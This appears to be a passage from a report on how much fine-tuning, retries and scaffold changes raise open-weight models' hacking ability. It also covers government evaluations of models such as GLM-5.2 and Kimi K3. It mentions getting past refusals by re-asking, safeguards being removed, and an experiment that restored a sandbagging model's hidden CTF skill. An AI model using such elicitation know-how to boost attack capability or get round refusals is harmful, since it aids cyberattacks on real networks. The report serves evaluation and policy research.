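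Better formatting doesn't seem to explain the five-epoch result, since failures from badly formatted output rose from 2.9 to 3.5 tasks and fell to 2.4 only after ten epochs. Persistence is harder to rule out. Wei and colleagues had removed the tool that let the agent give up, so training couldn't have made it quit less often, but the agent might still have used its rounds better.

Retries gave much stronger evidence of latent skill, without changing the model. The original model solved about 29 of the 36 tasks when given ten attempts at each, compared with 20 or 21 in one attempt. So it could solve eight or nine more tasks, but not reliably. Ideal training would have made it solve them on the first attempt. Self-training produced little or none of this improvement, perhaps because one run through the development tasks mostly collects solutions the model already finds easily.

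So the fine-tuning failed to bring out all of the model's skill, even though nobody had hidden it on purpose. An evaluator who had tested the model once, trained it on 33 runs and tested it once more would have seen almost no change and might have concluded there was nothing left to elicit.

### Where the 40% came from

The study's best-known result is that $36 of computing improved the agent's performance on InterCode by more than 40%. This is a relative improvement, not a gain in percentage points, and it did not come from fine-tuning.

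The 40% improvement is relative to a baseline success rate of 58% in one attempt, so it raised the rate to about 81%, a gain of 23 points. This was the best result that any of the five changes achieved within the budget. It came from repeated attempts with refined prompts, though plain retries did nearly as well.

The failure counts in the paper's appendix allow a rough comparison:

| What the attacker did | Average number of the 36 test tasks solved |
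|---|---|
| One attempt, original agent | 19.8 |
| One attempt, up to 30 rounds instead of 20 | 20.9 |
| One attempt after five epochs of self-training | 19.2 |
| One attempt after ten epochs of self-training | 19.4 |
| One attempt with a rewritten workflow | 22.8 |
| Ten attempts, same prompt | 29.0 |
| Ten attempts, refining the prompt each time | 29.3 |

The workflow figure is for the second version the model proposed. A much later version solved 22.6.

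Wei and colleagues rank prompt refinement as the most dangerous of the five changes, but its lead over plain retries was always less than one task in 36. Refined attempts also use more compute, so eight GPU-hours (hours of use of one chip) are enough for 15 of them or 33 plain ones.

Without any training, the rewritten scaffold eliminated the failures caused by badly formatted output. Fixing the software around the model may therefore give evaluators some of what they hope to gain from fine-tuning, with fewer resources.

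### What to try before fine-tuning

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This is also good advice for anyone planning to fine-tune. If they compare the trained model with a single attempt by the untrained one, they may credit training with tasks that a few retries would have solved.

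A fair comparison gives both models the same total compute, here eight GPU-hours. Self-training used 7.1 of them: 1.7 to collect the runs, 4.3 to train and 1.1 for one pass through the test tasks. The team estimates that the remaining time would allow at most three further attempts. An attacker who skipped training could make 33 attempts with the full eight GPU-hours.

This comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage because there were only 36 targets. An attacker only has to train the model once and can then use it as often as they like. At the same rate, one attempt at each of 3,600 targets would take about 112 GPU-hours, and collecting the runs and training on them would add only about 5%.

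Retries also don't help against a live target. Longer runs do, but Wei and colleagues found no further improvement beyond 40 rounds, which took about 2.5 GPU-hours. To do better, the attacker has to improve the model or its workflow before the attack. An evaluator mainly worried about live networks therefore has more reason to fine-tune than one worried about flaws in downloadable software.

Refusals can also change how models rank. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that refusals can largely determine the offensive scores of some recent closed models. Ten retries reveal little about the capability of a model that refuses every time, so the evaluator has to deal with the refusals first.

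Wei and colleagues tried one simple method on very little data, so these results don't show that fine-tuning is generally weak. They mention reinforcement learning as a stronger option but didn't test it. Wallace and colleagues did use it on gpt-oss, with little effect, but that model had already been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Describing an attacker by a compute budget

Setting a budget in GPU-hours lets evaluators test what "a low-resource attacker" could do. Wei and colleagues plotted performance against compute for each of the five changes, so a reader can choose a budget and see which change does best. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei calls compute an "imperfect, but convenient" measure of how much an attacker can improve a model. He suggests that a range of results across budgets may suit the question of foreseeable harm in negligence law better than a single test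 score. Some proposed laws also use compute to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

The $36 figure is a fairly rough measure of what an attacker would spend. It leaves out the cost of paying people to write the training code and of experiments that failed. Wei and colleagues say that an attacker would typically have to repeat the training with different settings to find what works, but their 7.1 GPU-hours cover a single training run. They also trained on 16 chips at once, for about 27 minutes. That's cheap, but an attacker still needs access to the hardware and must know how to use it.

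A compute budget also does not account for the data an attacker has. An attacker with $36 and a private collection of solved intrusions could probably do more than one with $3,600 and no data. Banning outside help let Wei and colleagues measure the effect of compute alone, but real attackers have no reason to follow this rule.

Results at one budget are also a poor guide to results at another. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt added roughly the same number of percentage points on its cyber tasks, and going from $36 to $1 million takes nearly 15 doublings. The budget matters especially for long tasks. The Decoder reports that agents need millions of tokens for a task that takes a human an hour and billions for one that takes a week. An eight-GPU-hour test could therefore be quite informative about school puzzles but nearly useless for judging a long intrusion.

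### Stronger models since

The Princeton results come from a 2024 model tested on school-level tasks. That model solved about 6% of Cybench in one attempt, whereas Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. A model that strong would have solved most of the InterCode tasks on the first attempt, so retries or training could have added almost nothing.

The small test set is another limitation, since each of its 36 tasks counts for nearly three percentage points. The team's confidence intervals cover the variation between runs on these tasks but not the effect of choosing different ones, so they understate the uncertainty. The tasks also come from the same competition as the training runs, and the team didn't report whether the self-trained model improved on NYU CTF or Cybench.

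Repeating the experiment on those harder sets would have been difficult. The Qwen model averaged 2.6 successes on Cybench's 40 tasks, so one run would have given it only two or three examples to train on. A stronger model would produce many more, which is one reason to expect self-training to work better now.

Nobody appears to have repeated the self-training test on a 2026 model. The closest follow-ups keep the weights fixed and change the software or instructions around the model.

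Fan and colleagues gave four much larger open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, up to 16 attempts at CTFs, penetration tests and real software flaws. Plain retries soon added little. Scores rose by an average of only 1.4 percentage points between the fourth attempt and the sixteenth, whereas the original model in the Princeton study gained nearly seven points between the fourth attempt and the tenth.

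Fan and colleagues then let each model diagnose its failures and revise its scaffold for the target. With the same limit of 16 attempts, the solve rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than with plain retries, and the models used 17.5% fewer tokens. They say the agent acquired capability beyond what repeated sampling could reach. In this report's terms, the gain is elicitation, because the weights never changed. The models had stopped improving with one scaffold but could still solve many more tasks with another, so a flat pass@k curve doesn't show that a model has reached its limit.

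In *SelfOp*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) instead improved an agent's written instructions, using fewer than 200 practice tasks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 38% to 55% and GPT-5.4's from 49% to 67.5%. Unlike a retry, the new instructions work on targets the agent hasn't seen, so they would also help an attacker who gets only one attempt.

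These gains relied on more outside help than Princeton's. The method also learns from descriptions of the flaws and from their patches, which Wei and colleagues' rule against outside help would exclude. When Ullah and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions written by the larger model, it reached 65%, ten points more than with its own instructions. Some of that extra gain may come from knowledge that the smaller model lacked.

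## Training open models on solutions from stronger ones

The Princeton researchers trained a model only on its own successes. Attackers can also use solutions from stronger models, write-ups that human players publish after competitions, and large collections of practice challenges. Several groups have trained open-weight models on this kind of material, mostly to build tools for defenders. The models usually improved a lot, but training on outside material makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from skills they already had.

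### Learning from human write-ups

CTF players often publish write-ups explaining how they solved a challenge, but the challenge itself has usually gone offline by then. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 6,188 write-ups to simulate the missing challenges, with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, in two roles. In one, the model played a contestant who couldn't see the write-up. In the other, it could see the write-up and made up the computer's responses to the contestant's commands, so no command ran on a real machine. It also gave small hints when the contestant got stuck.

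The team trained Qwen3 models on 9,464 of these simulated solutions, leaving out write-ups from any competition used in its tests. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 108 of 323 challenges from InterCode, NYU CTF and Cybench, up from 71 before the training. Only five of the 37 additional challenges it solved were from Cybench, the hardest set.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes how the same researchers then built 658 working challenges from a public archive. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted them, sometimes with a human write-up as a hint. Training the same Qwen3 model on 486 successful solutions raised the number of test challenges it solved from 71 to 103, out of 323.

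Both trained models slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3, which solved 98. This is likely because DeepSeek-V3 had access to human write-ups when it produced the training examples but not when it was tested.

### Moving to real software

Three studies from 2026 train models on tasks closer to real security work. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) taught a very small Qwen3 model to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary account. They first trained it on solutions by DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, and then used reinforcement learning.

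*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) planted 1,034 flaws in open-source programs and trained Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models on successful repairs. Repairing a flaw takes some of the same understanding as exploiting it. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a large Qwen 3.5 model on solutions by GLM-5.2 and tested it on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws in real software.

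| Study | Base model | Training examples | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 9,464 simulated solutions based on human write-ups | 323 CTF challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| *CTF-Dojo* | Qwen3, 32 billion | 486 solutions by two open-weight models | The same 323 challenges | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | 2,000 solutions by DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 scenarios, ten runs each | 40.8% | 79.2%, then 93.3% after reinforcement learning |
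| Lbath and colleagues | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 1,194 solutions by GPT-5.4-mini | 150 software repairs | 58.0% | 72.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | Solutions by GLM-5.2 | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |

The CyberGym gain may be somewhat inflated because some of the training tasks came from the same source as CyberGym's tasks: OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software. Any flaw that appears in both sets would give the trained model an advantage.

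OpenAI gained at most four points by training gpt-oss on a stronger model's solutions, perhaps because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Some developers now include security in agent training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the developer used reinforcement learning to train the model to reproduce real vulnerabilities. A stronger model's solutions might add less to such a model, whose score before fine-tuning already reflects some security training.

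### How many examples it takes

Training on a small number of solutions from a stronger model often has no effect or makes the weaker model worse. Lbath and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma on solutions by the 31-billion-parameter version. It solved 8.7% of the repair tasks before training, 3.6% after training on 220 solutions, 12.1% after 440 and 16.0% after 880. In the CTF-Dojo experiments, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 20.1% before training and 19.8% after training on 100 solutions.

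Perhaps the model first has to adjust to an unfamiliar way of working, so it succeeds less often before it improves. The Princeton team trained on only 33 solutions, so its weak result may be due more to the number of examples than to their source.

Scores kept rising with more examples. *CTF-Dojo* reports that its largest model improved almost linearly up to the full 486 solutions, and Gemma's scores showed no sign of levelling off at 880. This looks more like teaching than eliciting, because latent skill usually appears after a few examples, as Oak's did after one. But a model can also need hundreds of examples to pick up a habit, so a steady rise doesn't prove that it is learning security.

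*Cyber-Zero* used about twenty times as many examples as the other CTF study, but the 32-billion-parameter model solved only five more challenges. This doesn't show that more data stops helping, because the *Cyber-Zero* solutions were simulated, and each may have been less useful for training than one that had worked on a real challenge.

### How far the gains carry over

Training on CTFs also improves performance on CTFs from other competitions, as measured on 323 test challenges. Lbath and colleagues trained only on programs in C and C++ but also tested repairs in Go, JavaScript and Python. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma improved from 3.9% to 12.8% when it learned from GPT-5.4-mini. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma improved from 12.2% to 14.8%, about six more tasks out of 230, which could easily be chance.

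Narrower training carries over less well. The cryptography study discussed earlier, *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, generated 5,000 practice puzzles without solutions. Its Llama model's formatting improved early, but the share of puzzles it solved during training rose gradually from 10% to 30% over the whole run, so it was learning more than formatting. Of three versions trained with different amounts of hinting, two gained about 0.1 in pass@8 on a broader set of CTFs, and the third gained almost nothing. Only one version improved on a cryptography quiz.

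In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) used generated puzzles to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to find strings hidden in a Linux system. Its success rate on held-out puzzles rose from 11.6% to 43.6%. On InterCode, the training mainly changed which challenges the model could solve. Its forensics score rose by 33 percentage points, but it still solved only 32 of 100 challenges overall.

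Normann and colleagues ran the most informative test, although it rests on a single scenario, which used a type of weakness they deliberately left out of training. The model solved it in none of ten runs after imitation and in two of ten after reinforcement learning. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, without this training, solved it in all ten. Ten of the study's 12 scenarios used types of weakness that also appeared in training, with different details, and the final model solved those ten in every run.

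All of these tests use puzzles, single programs or single computers. They provide little evidence about long intrusions into a network.

### Missing knowledge or better habits?

A stronger model's solution may contain a fact about a cipher that the open model never knew. It also shows how to use the tools, what to do after an error and when to check an answer before submitting it. In supervised fine-tuning the open model learns to imitate all of this together, so you can't tell from a higher score which part it needed.

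A model's behaviour before training sometimes helps show whether fine-tuning added a skill or revealed one. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had specialised in software engineering, and its InterCode score rose from 0% to 46.2%. Most of that gain was probably skill the model already had but couldn't show. It had been failing because it didn't follow instructions, and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 34.1% of the tasks with no security training.

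Lbath and colleagues measured one habit directly, which was whether the model tested a repair after making it. They split the score into two parts:

score = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₂

Here c is the share of tasks on which the model tested a repair, q₁ is its success rate on those tasks, and q₂ is its success rate on the rest. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, c rose from 20.7% to 82.7%, while q₁ hardly changed. The model had been editing programs repeatedly without testing whether the edits worked, and its whole gain came from learning to test them.

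The 31-billion-parameter Gemma already tested its repairs on 92.7% of tasks. After training on GPT-5.4-mini's solutions, it tested them on every task, and its success rate on tested repairs rose from 62.6% to 72.7%. More testing alone would have raised its overall score from 58.0% to about 62.6% at most, because the tasks where it had skipped testing were probably harder than average. The other ten points came from better repairs, which might reflect new knowledge of flaws or other habits that this formula doesn't measure.

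Normann and colleagues left one scenario out of training. In that scenario, their model recognised the weakness but couldn't finish the attack, although it had become a very reliable agent elsewhere. They suggest that the small base model knew too little about the software involved.

In *CyberFactory*, Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a written procedure for analysing software while it produced the training solutions. GLM-5.2 used one of the procedure's main steps in nearly all runs with the procedure, but in only 4% without it. The trained Qwen model often took this step without being told to, while the original almost never did. The main comparison didn't include a test of the original Qwen model with the procedure, which would have been easy to add and useful. If reading the procedure would have raised the original's score from 29.6% to, say, 50%, most of the improvement from training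 would count as elicitation.

### Own solutions against borrowed ones

A better way to separate the two explanations is to train two copies of the same model on equal numbers of solutions to the same challenges. One copy trains on the model's own successful solutions and the other on a stronger model's. If both improve equally, the stronger model's solutions added nothing that the weaker model needed. If the second copy improves more, it learned something from the stronger model, though this could be a better habit rather than a new technique. Another copy could train only on the stronger model's solutions to challenges that the weaker model never solves by itself, since these are the most likely to contain techniques it lacks.

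Lbath and colleagues came closest to making this comparison. They trained the 31-billion-parameter Gemma on 880 of its own solutions and, separately, on the 1,194 by GPT-5.4-mini. Training on its own solutions raised its score from 58.0% to 64.7%, while training on GPT-5.4-mini's raised it to 72.7%. Just under half of the larger improvement was therefore possible without a stronger model.

However, the borrowed set was about a third larger, which might account for a point or two of the eight-point difference, judging by how the smaller Gemma improved with more examples. The two sets also covered different flaws, because GPT-5.4-mini solved tasks that Gemma couldn't.

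Chance may also have contributed to the difference. Of the 150 test tasks, 26 were solved only by the copy trained on borrowed solutions, and 14 only by the copy trained on its own. If the two copies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. It's reasonable to think the borrowed solutions helped more, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

On the repairs in other languages, training on Gemma's own solutions added only 0.2 points, while training on solutions from stronger models added 2.6. The smaller Gemma models also learned from the 31-billion-parameter model's solutions, but those came from a different model, so the results aren't evidence about self-training.

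The CTF-Dojo team could have run the same comparison on hacking tasks, because its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 17.2% of the practice challenges before any training. That was about 113 successes, more than three times as many as the Princeton team had. The study instead compared the two stronger teachers. Qwen3 reached 29.4% after training on Qwen3-Coder's solutions, 31.3% on DeepSeek-V3's and 31.9% on both.

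*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) uses much of the right design, though its tasks are outside security. It compares four teachers on tasks that all of them solved, with the same students, scaffold and training. Including the student as a fifth teacher would complete the comparison. But keeping only tasks that every model can solve removes the hard ones, where a stronger model has the most to teach.

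### Does borrowed skill count towards a model's own risk?

If the question is what an attacker could do, it doesn't matter where the skill came from. Normann and colleagues estimate that training their final model cost $121, excluding labor and discarded experiments. They published their data and the model itself, so an attacker could skip the training. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that making this kind of training more accessible could make offensive use easier. An evaluator who leaves out cheap public material therefore assumes that attackers are weaker than they are.

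The argument for leaving out this kind of training is that the stronger model or the human experts supplied the capability. Qwen and Gemma models of very different sizes all improved, which suggests that the training data would help almost any decent base model. An attacker could also use the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, directly. Its weights are public too, and it solved 99.2% of the scenarios on which Normann and colleagues' model reached 93.3%. Their small model is useful to an attacker mainly because it costs less and runs on an ordinary graphics card. Lbath and colleagues also defend their work by arguing that other models already have comparable capabilities.

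This argument about marginal risk is good when the teacher is at least as capable as the student and just as easy for an attacker to use. It is weaker for a closed teacher like GPT-5.4-mini, because a Gemma trained on its solutions came within 1.3 points of it on the repair tasks, and nobody can monitor a downloaded Gemma. It is weaker still when the student outperforms the teacher. Yang and colleagues' model scored 58.1% on CyberGym, while GLM-5.2 scored 43.3% alone and 46.5% with the written procedure and less time. Some of that difference must come from the base model or how they trained it, so they can't attribute all of the capability to GLM-5.2.

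Training that needs little computing can still depend on private data. *CT0* (2026) describes turning an open model with about 4 billion parameters into a security specialist in a few GPU-days on one workstation, with a larger open model as the teacher. But the training relied on a private collection of security work belonging to the company Alias Robotics. Most attackers could afford the computing but would have to build or steal a comparable collection, so a gain like this should be considered only when assessing attackers who could plausibly do that.

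## Government tests of open-weight models

Governments also test how well open-weight models can hack, often within weeks of release. Most of the public results come from AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. All of these results are for models as their developers released them. No national institute appears to have published a cyber evaluation of a model it first fine-tuned, though some may run such tests privately.

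### What AISI counts as elicitation

AISI describes elicitation experiments as ones that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training. Its published protocol gives five examples:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts
- tools such as a command line or internet access
- generating several answers and choosing the best
- a scaffold
- several copies of the model that criticise or debate one another

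None of these examples changes the model's weights, but AISI has a longer checklist, so leaving fine-tuning out of the examples doesn't mean that AISI rules it out. The word "enhance" could even cover teaching. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more compute.

The protocol also warns evaluators not to let test tasks leak into the data they use for elicitation. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends as a rule of thumb that evaluators set aside two to five tasks for first experiments, use 70–80% of the tasks to improve their prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. If AISI did this with a set of 70 hacking tasks, it would have only 14 to 21 left for the final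 score. The problem is worse for cyber ranges, because there are so few of them.

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, AISI's safeguards researchers call worst-case evaluations with adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. AISI's researchers know how to do this kind of training, since they helped run the experiment that restored Oak's hidden CTF skill. But that experiment was research on sandbagging, and AISI's published assessments of new open-weight models don't include anything like it.

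### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, looked for the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between the two releases.

AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. Eighteen should be solvable by someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

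AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when new. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

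AISI gave the models equal numbers of attempts and tokens, but an attacker might care more about money. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. If a target can be attacked repeatedly, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the open-weight models, because it pursued no specific elicitation that could have improved their performance. It did check one kind of elicitation by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. But that change applied to every model equally, whereas attackers can freely fine-tune only the open-weight ones. AISI gives no measurement to support the word "slightly".

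Refusals did little to lower these models' scores. V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly on reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. As with gpt-oss, fine-tuning could have raised the scores only by improving the models' habits or skills.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found it similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the institute downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it had the access needed to retrain it. Instead, CAISI tested the model with a simple standard agent, and says it did not test a version with the built-in safeguards removed.

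GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved writing exploits. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompting and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The choice of prompt also affected the results of CAISI's mathematics tests, where GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI had supplied.

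### Kimi K3, a week after launch

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. They ran only a small selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

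On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

These scores are sensitive to details of the test. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment doesn't explain why the figure is now 24%.

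### The newest estimates of the lag

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from several tests into an index of cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per Firefox release.

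On 8 December, AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, on three new ranges with stronger security than "The Last Ones". *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June, and that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held".

One of the new ranges, "Doing Life", is a small company network with real-time antivirus software and patched machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. With so few runs, Kimi's true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, and Mythos 5's from about 3% to 56%, so these results can't show which model is better. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal,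 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. AISI tested Kimi as released and switched off Mythos 5's safeguards.

Neither model completed "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models, also tested with their safeguards off, solved it in every completed run.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
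|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |

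The estimates agree fairly well, considering how different the tests are. But nobody had fine-tuned the models for hacking before testing them, so the estimates could all be too long.

### What an untuned score can support

An untuned score is good evidence for comparing models as released. For example, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss compared its hacking skill only with that of the closed model o3, but scores that CAISI published in December 2025 for several open-weight models help fill that gap. On the CTF benchmark Cybench, gpt-oss scored 49.5% and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5%. On CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, they scored 42.2% and 36.0%. This suggests gpt-oss was better at hacking than R1-0528 when it came out, which makes it harder to argue that its release added little to what open models could already do.

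Testing a model without fine-tuning also gives a lower bound on its capability. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once, so anyone who runs the released model has some chance of repeating that. It failed to run its own code on any of the ExploitBench targets, but that result doesn't show what it could do after more training.

Fine-tuning can even change the ranking of models. In the *CyberFactory* experiments, a Qwen model initially scored well below GLM-5.2 on CyberGym, but scored well above it after training on GLM-5.2's solutions.

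A modest gain from fine-tuning could take months off the estimated lag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed models score 70% on some test in July and have been improving by 5 points a month. An open-weight model released in July scores 45%. The lag is the difference in scores divided by the monthly improvement:

(70 − 45) / 5 = 5 months

If fine-tuning raises the open-weight model's score by 10 points to 55%, the lag falls to (70 − 55) / 5 = 3 months. If attackers need a month to do the training, the retrained model arrives four months after the first closed model at this level. The same 10-point gain shortens the lag more when closed models improve slowly: by four months if they improve by 2.5 points a month, compared with two months if they improve by 5.

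Closed models improve in jumps. GPT-5.5, which AISI dates to April 2026, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 21.4%. Fine-tuning would have had to add about 19 percentage points for it to match a closed model only two months older. That is more than OpenAI gained by fine-tuning gpt-oss on CTFs but less than the Qwen model gained on CyberGym. Nobody has published a test of how much GLM-5.2 would gain from fine-tuning.

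### After the weights are out

An evaluator can wait for a closed model to change and then retest it. An early account of AISI's approach lists several reasons to retest, including fine-tuning for a particular domain, a new interface that lets customers fine-tune the model, and new elicitation methods from other researchers. But once the weights are public, anyone can make these changes without telling AISI or the developer, using training methods that may not exist yet. The developer can stop offering the download, but this can only slow the model's spread.

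Kimi K3 shows how much a model can improve after release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Moonshot used reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of domains. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro, launched three months later, solved 81%.

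Moonshot had also removed material about cyberattacks from the training before the open release. The model may therefore have improved at hacking mainly by becoming a better programmer and a more reliable agent, as gpt-oss might have with better general habits. We can't tell from the scores how much of the skill Kimi K3 already had. But by October, the July assessment was badly wrong as a guide to what could be done with Kimi K3's weights.

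Few attackers could have done this training themselves, because Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters and Moonshot used a lot of computing power. They didn't need to, because Moonshot published the improved weights. Even if it had kept those weights private, any organisation with enough hardware could have tried similar training on the original model.

Moonshot also tested a version of K3.1 Pro that it had trained with the hacking material left in, and this version solved 90.5% of the tasks. An attacker with similar material might be able to bring the released model up to that level. However, the test may have had only 21 tasks, since the scores for all three Kimi versions, and the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for a DeepSeek model, match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. If so, removing the material lowered the score by only two tasks, which could easily be chance.

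It probably also matters when a developer removes such material. AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford jointly found that filtering harmful content out of the initial training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added later. A few dozen examples and a few minutes of training can undo many of the later defences. K3.1 Pro started from the finished Kimi K3, so Moonshot's cuts presumably didn't affect anything Kimi K3 had already learned. An institute could check this by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on a modest number of hacking tasks and measuring how quickly its score rose.

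### The case for testing without fine-tuning

One reason to test a model without fine-tuning it is speed. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. Fine-tuning a model of that size would have taken much longer, and they would first have needed either the weights or Moonshot's help. Defenders and officials want to know quickly whether a new model is dangerous, so a rough lower bound on its capability in July may be more useful to them than a better estimate in October.

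Scores are also easier to compare when the models haven't been fine-tuned. An institute can give every model the same agent and token budget, but the same training may help one model and harm another. In the experiments on locked models, the result of fine-tuning depended heavily on the method and sometimes varied widely between runs. If an institute trained GLM-5.2 well and Kimi K3 badly, its ranking would partly reflect that difference in training.

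Fine-tuning tests also require staff time, hardware and test tasks. The International Network names cost control as one of three principles for designing an evaluation, because outside evaluators often have limited resources. An institute that trains a model to be better at hacking also has to keep that model secure.

Fine-tuning sometimes wouldn't change the conclusion. K3.1 Pro, with no special training by AISI, broke into a patched network with antivirus software in three out of ten runs. That is enough to show that a freely available model can attack small company networks.

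These arguments are persuasive if the institutes only want to compare released models or give an early warning. But AISI also concludes from the lag that defenders have a short time to prepare before today's best hacking capabilities may become available without safeguards. That time depends on what attackers can get an open-weight model to do, so leaving out fine-tuning is likely to make it look longer than it is. The International Network's guidance similarly says that evaluators should hold prompts and settings constant for some comparisons, but that finding out what a model can do means eliciting its best performance.

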